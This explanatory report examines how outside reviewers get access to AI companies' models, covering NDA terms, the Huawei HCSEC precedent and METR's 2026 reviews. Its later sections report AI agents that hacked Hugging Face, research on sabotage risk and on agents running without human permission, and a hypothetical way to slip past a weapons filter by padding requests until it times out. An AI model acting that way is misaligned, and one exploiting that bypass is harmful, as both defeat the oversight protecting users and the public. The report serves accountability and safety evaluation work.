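Evaluators with black-box access can query a model but cannot see inside it. They can find dangerous abilities this way, especially if they get a version without safeguards and can read the model's written reasoning. But they cannot try every possible request, and the method has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

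Grey-box access also shows reviewers some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. Reviewers then need fewer repeated tests to get a reliable average. They may also train the model further on their own data to bring out abilities it does not normally show. The risk is that a skilled reviewer can use those probabilities to calculate details of the model's size and design.

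White-box access lets reviewers see all of a model's internal activity and alter it. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to give the most accurate results, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a model with private weights. Reviewers can do this work without their own copy of the model, either by sending instructions to the company's servers or by visiting its offices. With a copy they could work unobserved, but they would have to guard it as well as the company does, which few small organisations could manage.

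Reviewers also need enough time to use their access. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the evaluator Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three packages. AL1 offers black-box queries and minimal information, and suits minor updates. AL2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the company's own tests, and they think leading companies could offer it now without much security risk. AL3 offers white-box access and full internal reports, and suits a model whose release depends on the result of the review. They read the EU code as requiring at least AL1, although they accept that its wording is open to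 interpretation. Giving reviewers a lot of one kind of access does not make up for refusing another. For example, a reviewer with the entire training dataset would still struggle to find a backdoor just by asking the model questions.

Companies can reduce the risks of giving reviewers deeper access by using accounts that expire, records of every file a reviewer opens, and supervised reading rooms. These controls make a leak less likely, while an NDA works mostly through the threat of punishment after one. A company with good controls therefore has less reason to demand a sweeping NDA.

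### The clauses of an NDA

How much a non-disclosure contract restricts a reviewer depends on how it defines confidential information. At the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Britain, staff on Huawei's payroll inspected the Chinese company's telecoms equipment under an official oversight board. The terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) make everything that members receive in connection with the board confidential, unless the owner of the information agrees in writing to release it. This covers trivial information as well as source code. The usual exceptions apply to information that was already public, that the member already had, or that somebody else was free to pass on. The clause also allows the board to make its annual report. A better definition would list the kinds of secret it covers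 and state that a reviewer's own conclusions are never confidential.

A permitted-use clause lets the reviewer use the information only for the review, not to trade in the company's shares or advise a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could pass on know-how without meaning to, so a company has good reason to want this clause. But wording that is too tight would prevent reviewers from comparing one company's safeguards with another's, or from warning a regulator that three companies share a flaw.

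A reviewer's duty of confidentiality should last only as long as the secret is worth protecting. That could be indefinitely for model weights, a few years for a training method, and a few weeks for a flaw that engineers are repairing. HCSEC's confidentiality clause has no end date. A contract that sets one long period for all information could stop a reviewer from discussing a safety failure years after the company had withdrawn the model.

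Most NDAs let people obey a court order, and HCSEC's did. It had no separate exception for whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger without the organisation's permission. Statutes fill part of this gap:

- American federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law.
- British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, including about dangers to health or safety.
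- The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees and, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act.
- California's SB 53 protects employees of large AI developers who work on safety risks and report a serious danger.

These laws could still fail to protect an outside reviewer. A flaw may be dangerous but legal, and a reviewer employed by another organisation may not count as the company's worker. The contract should therefore name bodies the reviewer may always contact, such as a safety regulator, and the company should promise not to sue the reviewer or end the review for contacting them.

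If the company has the right to redact or approve a report, the deadline for using that right matters almost as much as its scope. Without a deadline, the company can delay the report until the model is obsolete. Ten working days would be enough for most reports, and a company that hasn't responded by then should be treated as having consented.

If omissions must be marked, readers learn where the company removed something, what kind of information it was and whether the missing text affects the conclusions. Without such marks, a report can look complete even when the company has removed the most damaging page.

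Someone has to settle disputes over what is confidential. A court could take months, and a small nonprofit may concede because it cannot afford the lawyers, or the damages if it loses. An arbitrator allowed to read the disputed passage could decide within days. At HCSEC, the final say belonged to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which chaired the oversight board.

### A serious flaw under three contracts

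Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, lets Tom Akers, a security engineer at an outside testing firm, read its chatbot's code on a laptop in its office. A filter is supposed to check every request for signs that the user wants help building a weapon. Akers finds that if the filter takes longer than two seconds, the chatbot answers anyway, so a user can get past the filter by padding a request with enough text to slow it down. Larkfield's engineers agree and say a proper repair will take six weeks.

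If Larkfield has a right to approve the report, it can block publication. It might fix the flaw promptly, but nobody outside would know if it took a year. It could also offer to approve the report if the finding is removed, which would leave a true but misleading statement that the filter blocked 99% of the requests Akers tested. His firm could refuse to put its name on that version, but the NDA would stop it from explaining why.

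If Larkfield could redact the report but had to add a public note about any redaction, it could remove the two-second limit and the trick with long requests from the text, since an attacker could use both. The published report would still state that Akers had found a serious flaw in a safeguard, that Larkfield had removed the technical details, and that he still concluded the safeguard was unreliable. Customers could then ask Larkfield about the flaw.

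A drawback of the note is that it tells attackers there is something to look for. To reduce this risk, security researchers often tell the software maker about a flaw first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, even if the maker has not fixed it. Akers's contract could include a similar delay, but people would be using a chatbot with a broken filter in the meantime.

An exception for urgent safety risks would cover that period. If Akers reasonably believed that the flaw could lead to death or serious injury, he could tell Larkfield's directors and a named public authority within a day, without permission. If Larkfield had neither repaired the flaw nor switched off the affected feature within a week, he could issue a public warning that left out the method. Larkfield would worry that a mistaken warning could lose it a lot of business, but going first to an authority that must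 itself keep secrets deals with most of that worry. It would be unreasonable to require Larkfield to agree that the risk was urgent, because Akers would need the exception most when Larkfield disagreed.

Most findings are not urgent, so the exception should supplement the redaction right, not replace it. AI reviews already include redactions, as METR's 2026 reports did.

### How METR keeps companies' secrets

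Reviewing organizations also need internal rules, because an employee can break an NDA by accident. METR has published an outline of its system for handling confidential information, current as of February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to open only to the people on one project. When a company gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers, and they work on a separate copy of METR's software that other staff cannot open.

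New METR employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry shown on a meeting-room screen. Confirming that METR does not have access to one model can also reveal information, because refusing to comment on the next model would then suggest that METR does have access to it. Betting on public prediction markets is another risk if staff may have inside knowledge.

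The policy also limits what staff may say about AI companies. Their comments should rest only on public information. They may make specific points, such as that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task.

This rule is reasonable because a listener could take a casual remark as a hint about an unreleased model. But it means that some of the people who know most about a company's models may not use that knowledge in public debate. A listener cannot tell whether an evaluator who keeps quiet is reassured, worried or uninformed. METR also restricts knowledge of which developer's unreleased model it is testing, so outsiders may not realise that someone commenting on a company works for an organisation that currently depends on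 it for access. Disclosing this later helps, but the disclosure may come after the debate about a release is over.

### Reviewers' privacy from the company

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators also have secrets, which current arrangements hardly protect. They define the problem with sets. Pₘ is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and Rₘ is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. Pₑ and Rₑ are the corresponding sets for the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if Pₘ ∩ Rₑ or Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is not empty, which means that one side needs something the other wants to hide. If neither intersection is empty, the problem is mutual, and protecting only the company's secrets does not solve it.

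The test is the main thing an evaluator needs to keep secret. If the company records the questions, they may end up in its training data, and the next model could give memorised answers. Some tests also contain dangerous information, for instance about hacking. Even knowing how an evaluator calculates a score can help a company raise it without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to detect official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and to change how their emission controls worked. An AI company would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model itself.

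Evaluators commonly use a model through the company's servers, so the company could record everything they type. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but an evaluator may not be able to verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Reading code on a company's laptop creates a similar problem, since Larkfield could see which files Akers opened and work out what he was looking for.

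Companies have some good reasons to watch evaluators work, such as checking that they stay within the agreed limits and sometimes helping them. After METR, then part of ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could instead give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators working unobserved might still waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would be more independent.

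Others might object that the public should be able to see how evaluators work, since a secret test may be a bad one. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling and suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators' methods without publishing them.

Technical solutions exist, but they are at an early stage. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a company is not recording an evaluator's queries. In one trial, secure hardware partly protected both sides' secrets, but it could run only standard tests and revealed the model's design to the evaluator. A trusted intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs would require no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control. For now, the easiest step is a mutual NDA in which the company promises not to record the tests or train on them, though the evaluator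 would still have to trust that promise.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) provides the best evidence in this section of how code review works under confidentiality, because its overseers published detailed reports for several years. It opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government to manage the risks of using Huawei's equipment in critical networks. Its staff searched Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether people who worked for Huawei could be independent enough. It recommended that GCHQ employ them, or at least that the government strengthen oversight and take more part in choosing them.

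In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), National Security Adviser Kim Darroch decided that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. He accepted that this appeared to create conflicts of interest, but thought it the best way to keep complete access to products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone it did not employ. Outside reviewers could face the same difficulty at an AI company that licenses data or software from others.

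Darroch recommended more government control instead. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff, and an oversight board would check the centre's performance and independence. The board began work in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. By 2021 its members also included two more Huawei executives, the centre's managing director, civil servants, and representatives of BT and Vodafone.

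Staff at the centre needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and had moved to a new building. Government security teams judged the building secure enough, and Huawei approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

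#### What the inspectors found

From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the government, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might get the full details only after the British side had had time to protect itself, as happened in 2019. Akers's exception for urgent risks is much milder, since Larkfield would know everything he knew.

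The board also criticised Huawei in public. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered "only limited assurance" about the company's equipment. A year later, the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. Inspectors had reported several hundred weaknesses and other issues to phone companies in 2018. In one product, they found code that gave a safe-sounding name to an unsafe function, and the board suspected that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The law firm Skadden's briefing *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) describes the 2019 report as the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's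 security by a national government up to then.

All the board's members, including Huawei's, agreed to that report, which had no confidential annex. So having company representatives on a board doesn't always prevent harsh criticism. GCHQ's right to make the final decision probably helped, because Huawei's members could not have blocked the report by refusing to agree.

The most useful finding for AI reviewers is that the inspectors could not be sure they had read the code used to build the products. Source code is converted into a form that network equipment can run, so to check that a product matches its source code, inspectors have to convert the code themselves and compare the result with the version in use. In 2018 they could not do this at any useful scale because Huawei's software build process was too disorderly. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight product versions, but each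 match was a special project. An AI reviewer has the same problem if the company could change a model between testing and release.

#### Audits of the centre's independence

The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year to check whether it could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The government paid for the audits, and the auditors had security clearance. They examined the centre's budget, staffing, purchasing, planning and reporting, and the support it got from Huawei.

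The auditors had no major concerns for 2018. Their one formal finding was that Huawei sometimes missed its deadlines of 30 days for source code and 12 weeks for hardware. The problem continued, and in 2020 Huawei was late on six of nine hardware requests. The auditors also found that a letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff had expired in December 2020 without a replacement. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted both findings but concluded that neither had affected the centre's independence or effectiveness that year.

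The board agreed that the auditors would not judge the quality of the technical work or whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. The auditors also took as given that the centre had to work within a budget it agreed with Huawei. The board's deputy chair, a Huawei executive, had to consent to the choice of auditor. A good audit result therefore showed that the centre followed its rules, but not that those rules made it independent.

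#### Limits of the model

The NCSC was meant to have sole discretion over which products the centre examined. In 2020 a contractual matter limited that choice in practice, and the board insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly restrict it. The trade restrictions that the United States placed on Huawei's British company in 2019 also applied to the centre and delayed some of its tools and equipment. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company that Huawei still indirectly owned.

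Commercial confidentiality limited what the public learned. The board promised to consider Huawei's claims of commercial sensitivity, provided it could still report properly on risks to British security. In 2019 a minister declined to tell Parliament which equipment the centre had and had not evaluated, calling the details commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

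Huawei also used the reviews in its publicity. In a published response, its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed the 2019 report attested that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The NCSC did not blame the Chinese state for the defects it knew about, but the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

Inspectors were also better at finding flaws than at changing the company. In 2020 Huawei repaired all the weaknesses that the centre had reported, as the board expected, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality. That July, the government ordered Huawei's equipment to be removed from British 5G networks by 2027. New American sanctions had made the NCSC doubt that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance about some products.

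The government, not Huawei, apparently stopped the public reports. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says that none appeared for nearly two years after the 2021 report and, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. A rule that the board must publish every year, with redactions if necessary, would have made the reports harder to stop.

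### Whether reviewers should sign at all

Some people would object to every arrangement described here, because the public has to rely on a reviewer who has promised to keep some of the evidence secret. Outsiders can't check a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. A reviewer who signs an NDA may also become wary of discussing things they could have learned elsewhere, since it can be hard to prove where an idea came from. Companies can invite only the reviewers who accept their terms, and then advertise the review as proof of openness. People who object for these reasons would say the public is better served by critics who are free to publish everything they know, even if they know less.

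Reviewers can sometimes get access without an NDA, although defenders of NDAs usually say otherwise. The DeepMind Health panel signed a short pledge instead. But a developer has more to lose by showing someone its weights than DeepMind had by showing the panel a hospital app, and even a company willing to share its own secrets may owe secrecy to suppliers and users. Access to code can help reviewers find problems. HCSEC's inspectors found hundreds of weaknesses in a year, many of which a critic without the source code would probably have missed.

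Reviewers' need for access does not justify giving the company a right to approve what they publish, because the public gains little from a reviewer whose findings the company can suppress. A narrower NDA is usually worth signing if it allows urgent warnings and lets readers see where the company has removed something. Readers can judge whether an NDA meets these conditions only if they can read it. The clauses on redaction, deadlines and disputes contain no trade secrets, so reviewers could refuse to sign unless the company agrees to make those clauses public.

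## What outside reviewers could and could not do inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies showed outside reviewers more of their unreleased models and internal records than before, and the reviewers published many of the terms of that access. The fullest example is METR, a nonprofit evaluator that examined four companies at once, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and sent two researchers to OpenAI after a serious incident. METR was not paid for this work, so its record helps show what pressure a company can still put on a reviewer that works closely with it but takes no money from it.

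### METR's money and its free models

METR gets most of its funding from donors, including charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies.

METR has tightened its rule on individual donors. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Including directed donations prevents an employee from having a charitable fund send the money instead.

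Few reviewers could afford to be this strict about industry money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but a small testing firm that turned down the industry's money might close.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR has to run a model to test it, and paying the list price would only pass donors' money to the company under review. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. This gives a company some leverage, because METR would have to pay for those tokens or do less of this work if the company withdrew them.

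Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR would meet that standard more clearly if it paid for the tokens it uses for work other than reviews, which it can probably now afford. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

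METR can evaluate a public model without anyone's permission. Three of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists were done without any company's involvement, and all three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or the Qwen family. METR does need permission to examine unreleased models and internal records, which were the main subject of its work in 2026.

### Checking Anthropic's own risk reports

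In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, meaning that they would secretly work against the people using them. For the review, METR received non-public evidence, including existing, unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on this evidence. It also warned that its methods would not have been reliable if the developer had been trying to game the review.

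A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public something about the redacted parts. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and summarized the redactions in its review.

METR's next review showed a gap in this check. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on AI that automates AI research. The section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic kept private, such as a survey of how its staff used models, but it contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Unlike a redaction, an omission isn't visible in the report, so reviewers should ask to judge omissions as well.

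In the same May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample and the wording of the questions were poor and earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin a much deeper study. This is some evidence against the fear that companies never invite critical reviewers back, but it is weak because METR had only faulted the quality of an argument, which is somewhat embarrassing for a company. Nobody yet knows what would happen after a finding that delayed a major product.

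### The pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own businesses. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the pilot worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes as it works. It also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
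2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval, and made minor edits after they commented.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluations for approval. They could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had also been redacted. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of these redactions affected the conclusions.

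The pilot's weakest term allowed a company to leave for any reason, without METR telling the public, until the company approved the use of its information. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, had joined as a fifth participant, read a damning private report and left the next day. The public report would still have named four companies, and readers would not have known that a fifth had dropped out. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under these terms METR could not have announced it.

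The exit option also weakened the ban on vetoes. A company could not block the public report, but it could read METR's private findings and then withdraw from the public version, which gave it something close to a right to approve its own part. METR offered the exit partly to keep good relations with the companies. It could fix the problem by naming the participants on the first day, but some companies might then refuse to join, so a stricter pilot might have covered two companies instead of four.

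#### Redaction statements

METR begins these reports by stating whether a company redacted anything important to the conclusions. In the pilot report, METR said that no company had done so, except where the report noted otherwise.

Such a statement is much better than none, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR admits that this judgement was subjective, and that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims without METR flagging the removals. Many small cuts could make a report less persuasive even if none changed its conclusions. A count of the redactions, with a word or two on the type of each, would reveal few secrets and show readers how heavily each company had cut.

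#### What METR held back

A redaction statement covers what a company removes, but not what the reviewer chooses to leave out. METR was unusually frank about this, saying that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. For example, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the assessment.

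The last of these is ordinary editing, and a careful reviewer with no ties might do the same. Avoiding comparisons hurts the public more, because a legislator or a customer would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least well, and METR is one of the few organisations that could tell them.

One reader commented below METR's summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems true of access, and the theory of capture would predict it.

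Still, the main finding was unflattering to the companies. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made this very hard to stop. METR stands by its conclusions. Its openness about the pressure makes them easier to believe, but readers cannot easily tell how much to discount them. The same problem arose with disclosure in the experiment with the jar of coins.

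### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, both nonprofits that work on AI safety. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), part of which covers the limits of their work.

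The outside reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They took no payment. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done and written, and its staff answered the reviewers' questions while still trying to understand the incident themselves.

The investigation's narrow scope covered seven set questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and its plans to prevent another. Four weeks earlier, METR had published an outline of the questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might need.

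The investigators also could not query the main model involved in the hack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterward and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not put the model back in the same situation with one detail changed, which is a good way to find out why it acted as it did. They had to rely mostly on what the model had written at the time.

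#### Using the company's model to investigate the company

The three investigators could not read a thousand long transcripts in six days, so they used AI to analyse them. They estimated that this took about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's list prices, and OpenAI covered the full cost. This threatened their independence less than the sum suggests, because they could use the tokens only for the investigation and gained nothing personally from a larger allowance. But no small nonprofit could replace that much funding at short notice, so OpenAI could have limited the inquiry by providing fewer tokens.

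The investigators' choice of tool is more worrying, because they mainly analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious, and a second analysis then suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators saw no specific evidence that either analysis had understated the conduct on purpose. But even an unintentional error of this kind would favour the company. A reviewer could reduce the risk by having a different developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts.

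#### Redactions and edits to tone

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides looked for wording both could accept to describe what was missing. According to the redaction statement, nothing else important to the conclusions was cut.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they made corrections and edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. Most reviewers let a company correct mistakes, and some changes of tone make a report fairer, but tone also affects what readers conclude. "OpenAI failed to notice" and "OpenAI did not at first notice" describe the same event, and no redaction statement would reveal that a reviewer had swapped one for the other. The Government Accountability Office addresses this problem by printing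 the written comments of the agencies it audits in its reports, so that readers can see what an agency objected to and how the auditors replied.

#### Whether it was independent

Some critics refused to call the report independent, arguing that OpenAI had decided how much the investigators could see, could remove whatever it disliked, and could decline to invite them again. They thought that few other industries would call such an arrangement independent, and that OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the scrutiny. Others welcomed the report but thought the team was far too small and asked too few questions, because the public most needed to know whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Several wanted investigators to have compulsory powers closer to those of air accident investigators.

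The investigators defend their work partly by arguing that the alternative was worse, since the public would have had only OpenAI's own account. They think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and they regard the exercise as an excellent precedent. They also never hid the restrictions, and much of what the critics said about the terms came from the report itself.

Both sides are partly right, because the investigation was independent in some ways and not in others. The critics are right that the investigators were not free to choose their questions and that OpenAI could censor what they reported. But the investigators' conclusions appear to be their own. They published a detailed and alarming account of misconduct by OpenAI's agents, and a company with full control of the text would surely have preferred a shorter and vaguer one. "Outside investigation on OpenAI's terms" would have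 been a more accurate title than "independent investigation".

The investigators' report is good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI had been careless, which was outside its scope. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so their names are not an endorsement of OpenAI's version.

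### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest stay, at Anthropic, began two weeks before the OpenAI report came out. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

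Anthropic showed METR's reviewers a great deal, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted heavily. According to the report's redaction statement, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

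That reason is plausible, but the cuts left the public with a much weaker case than the one METR had seen. METR's estimate that progress had become about twice as fast rests partly on evidence that nobody outside can check. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Someone with only these figures might conclude that the pace of progress had barely changed or had nearly tripled.

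METR did what it could within these terms by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. The statement in the Anthropic report also shows that METR was willing to write one that was not reassuring. Readers could not have known this if every report had carried a reassuring statement, as the pilot and the OpenAI report did.

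#### A difference between the public and private versions

The clearest benefit of this access came from a companion review. Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR could also read the private version of the report, and Brinsa describes how the versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic estimated a speedup factor of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

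METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It disagreed with the company on one point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 affects whether a model has crossed a line in Anthropic's safety policy.

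An outsider with only the public report could not have made this criticism, and a reviewer employed by Anthropic could probably have made it only in a memo. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the private figures, so it deserves some credit for letting METR publish them.

Reactions to the redactions were fairly mild. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having a report at all. He also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. This would be a good use of a subpoena, because legislators can learn from METR's report that the evidence exists and roughly what it concerns.

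### The three exercises compared

| Question | Pilot with four companies | Investigation at OpenAI | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | METR ran it, with each company's consent | OpenAI admitted two people from METR and one from Redwood | Anthropic admitted a METR team |
| Who can remove? | A company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information | OpenAI controlled entry, and extended the visit twice | Anthropic controlled entry |
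| Who pays? | METR's donors; companies gave free use of models | The reviewers took no pay; OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of tokens | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free tokens |
| Who decides what they see? | The companies, which shared their most capable internal models | OpenAI, which shared over 1,000 transcripts but not the main model | Anthropic, which shared internal data and about 15 interviews |
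| Who sets the questions? | METR, on risks from internal agents | Seven questions and set dates, agreed in advance | One broad question, about the pace of research |
| Who approves publication? | METR; companies could redact their own information | The reviewers; OpenAI could redact, and they edited after its comments | METR; Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
| What must the company do? | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty |

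The answers on pay are about as good as anyone could hope for, but they did not settle the other questions. In all three columns, the company decided what to show and what to cut. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them, but their case is only a partial guide because they could measure a chimney's smoke without first agreeing with the factory on which measurements to publish.

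The last row is also weak. METR can tell a company that its argument does not support its conclusion, but the company can proceed anyway.

### What changed in October

During 2026, METR and Redwood staff also spent three-week periods inside Anthropic and OpenAI testing how well the companies monitored their own agents, and reported weaknesses at both. By the autumn, the companies had some experience hosting METR, and the terms became more settled.

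On 14 October METR published its current approach to risk assessment, which gives it the right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The Anthropic assessment already followed this rule. METR has also listed the questions it wants to ask at any developer: whether training might be hiding worse behaviour than the company has seen, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company that agreed to this list would be answering the reviewer's questions, whereas the inquiry at OpenAI was limited to a short list and a few weeks in summer.

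A day later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR is free to publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

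| Term | Before | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected data, documents and interviews | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| What Anthropic may redact | Any non-public information | Information in categories fixed in advance |
| Who decides what counts | Anthropic | Anthropic |

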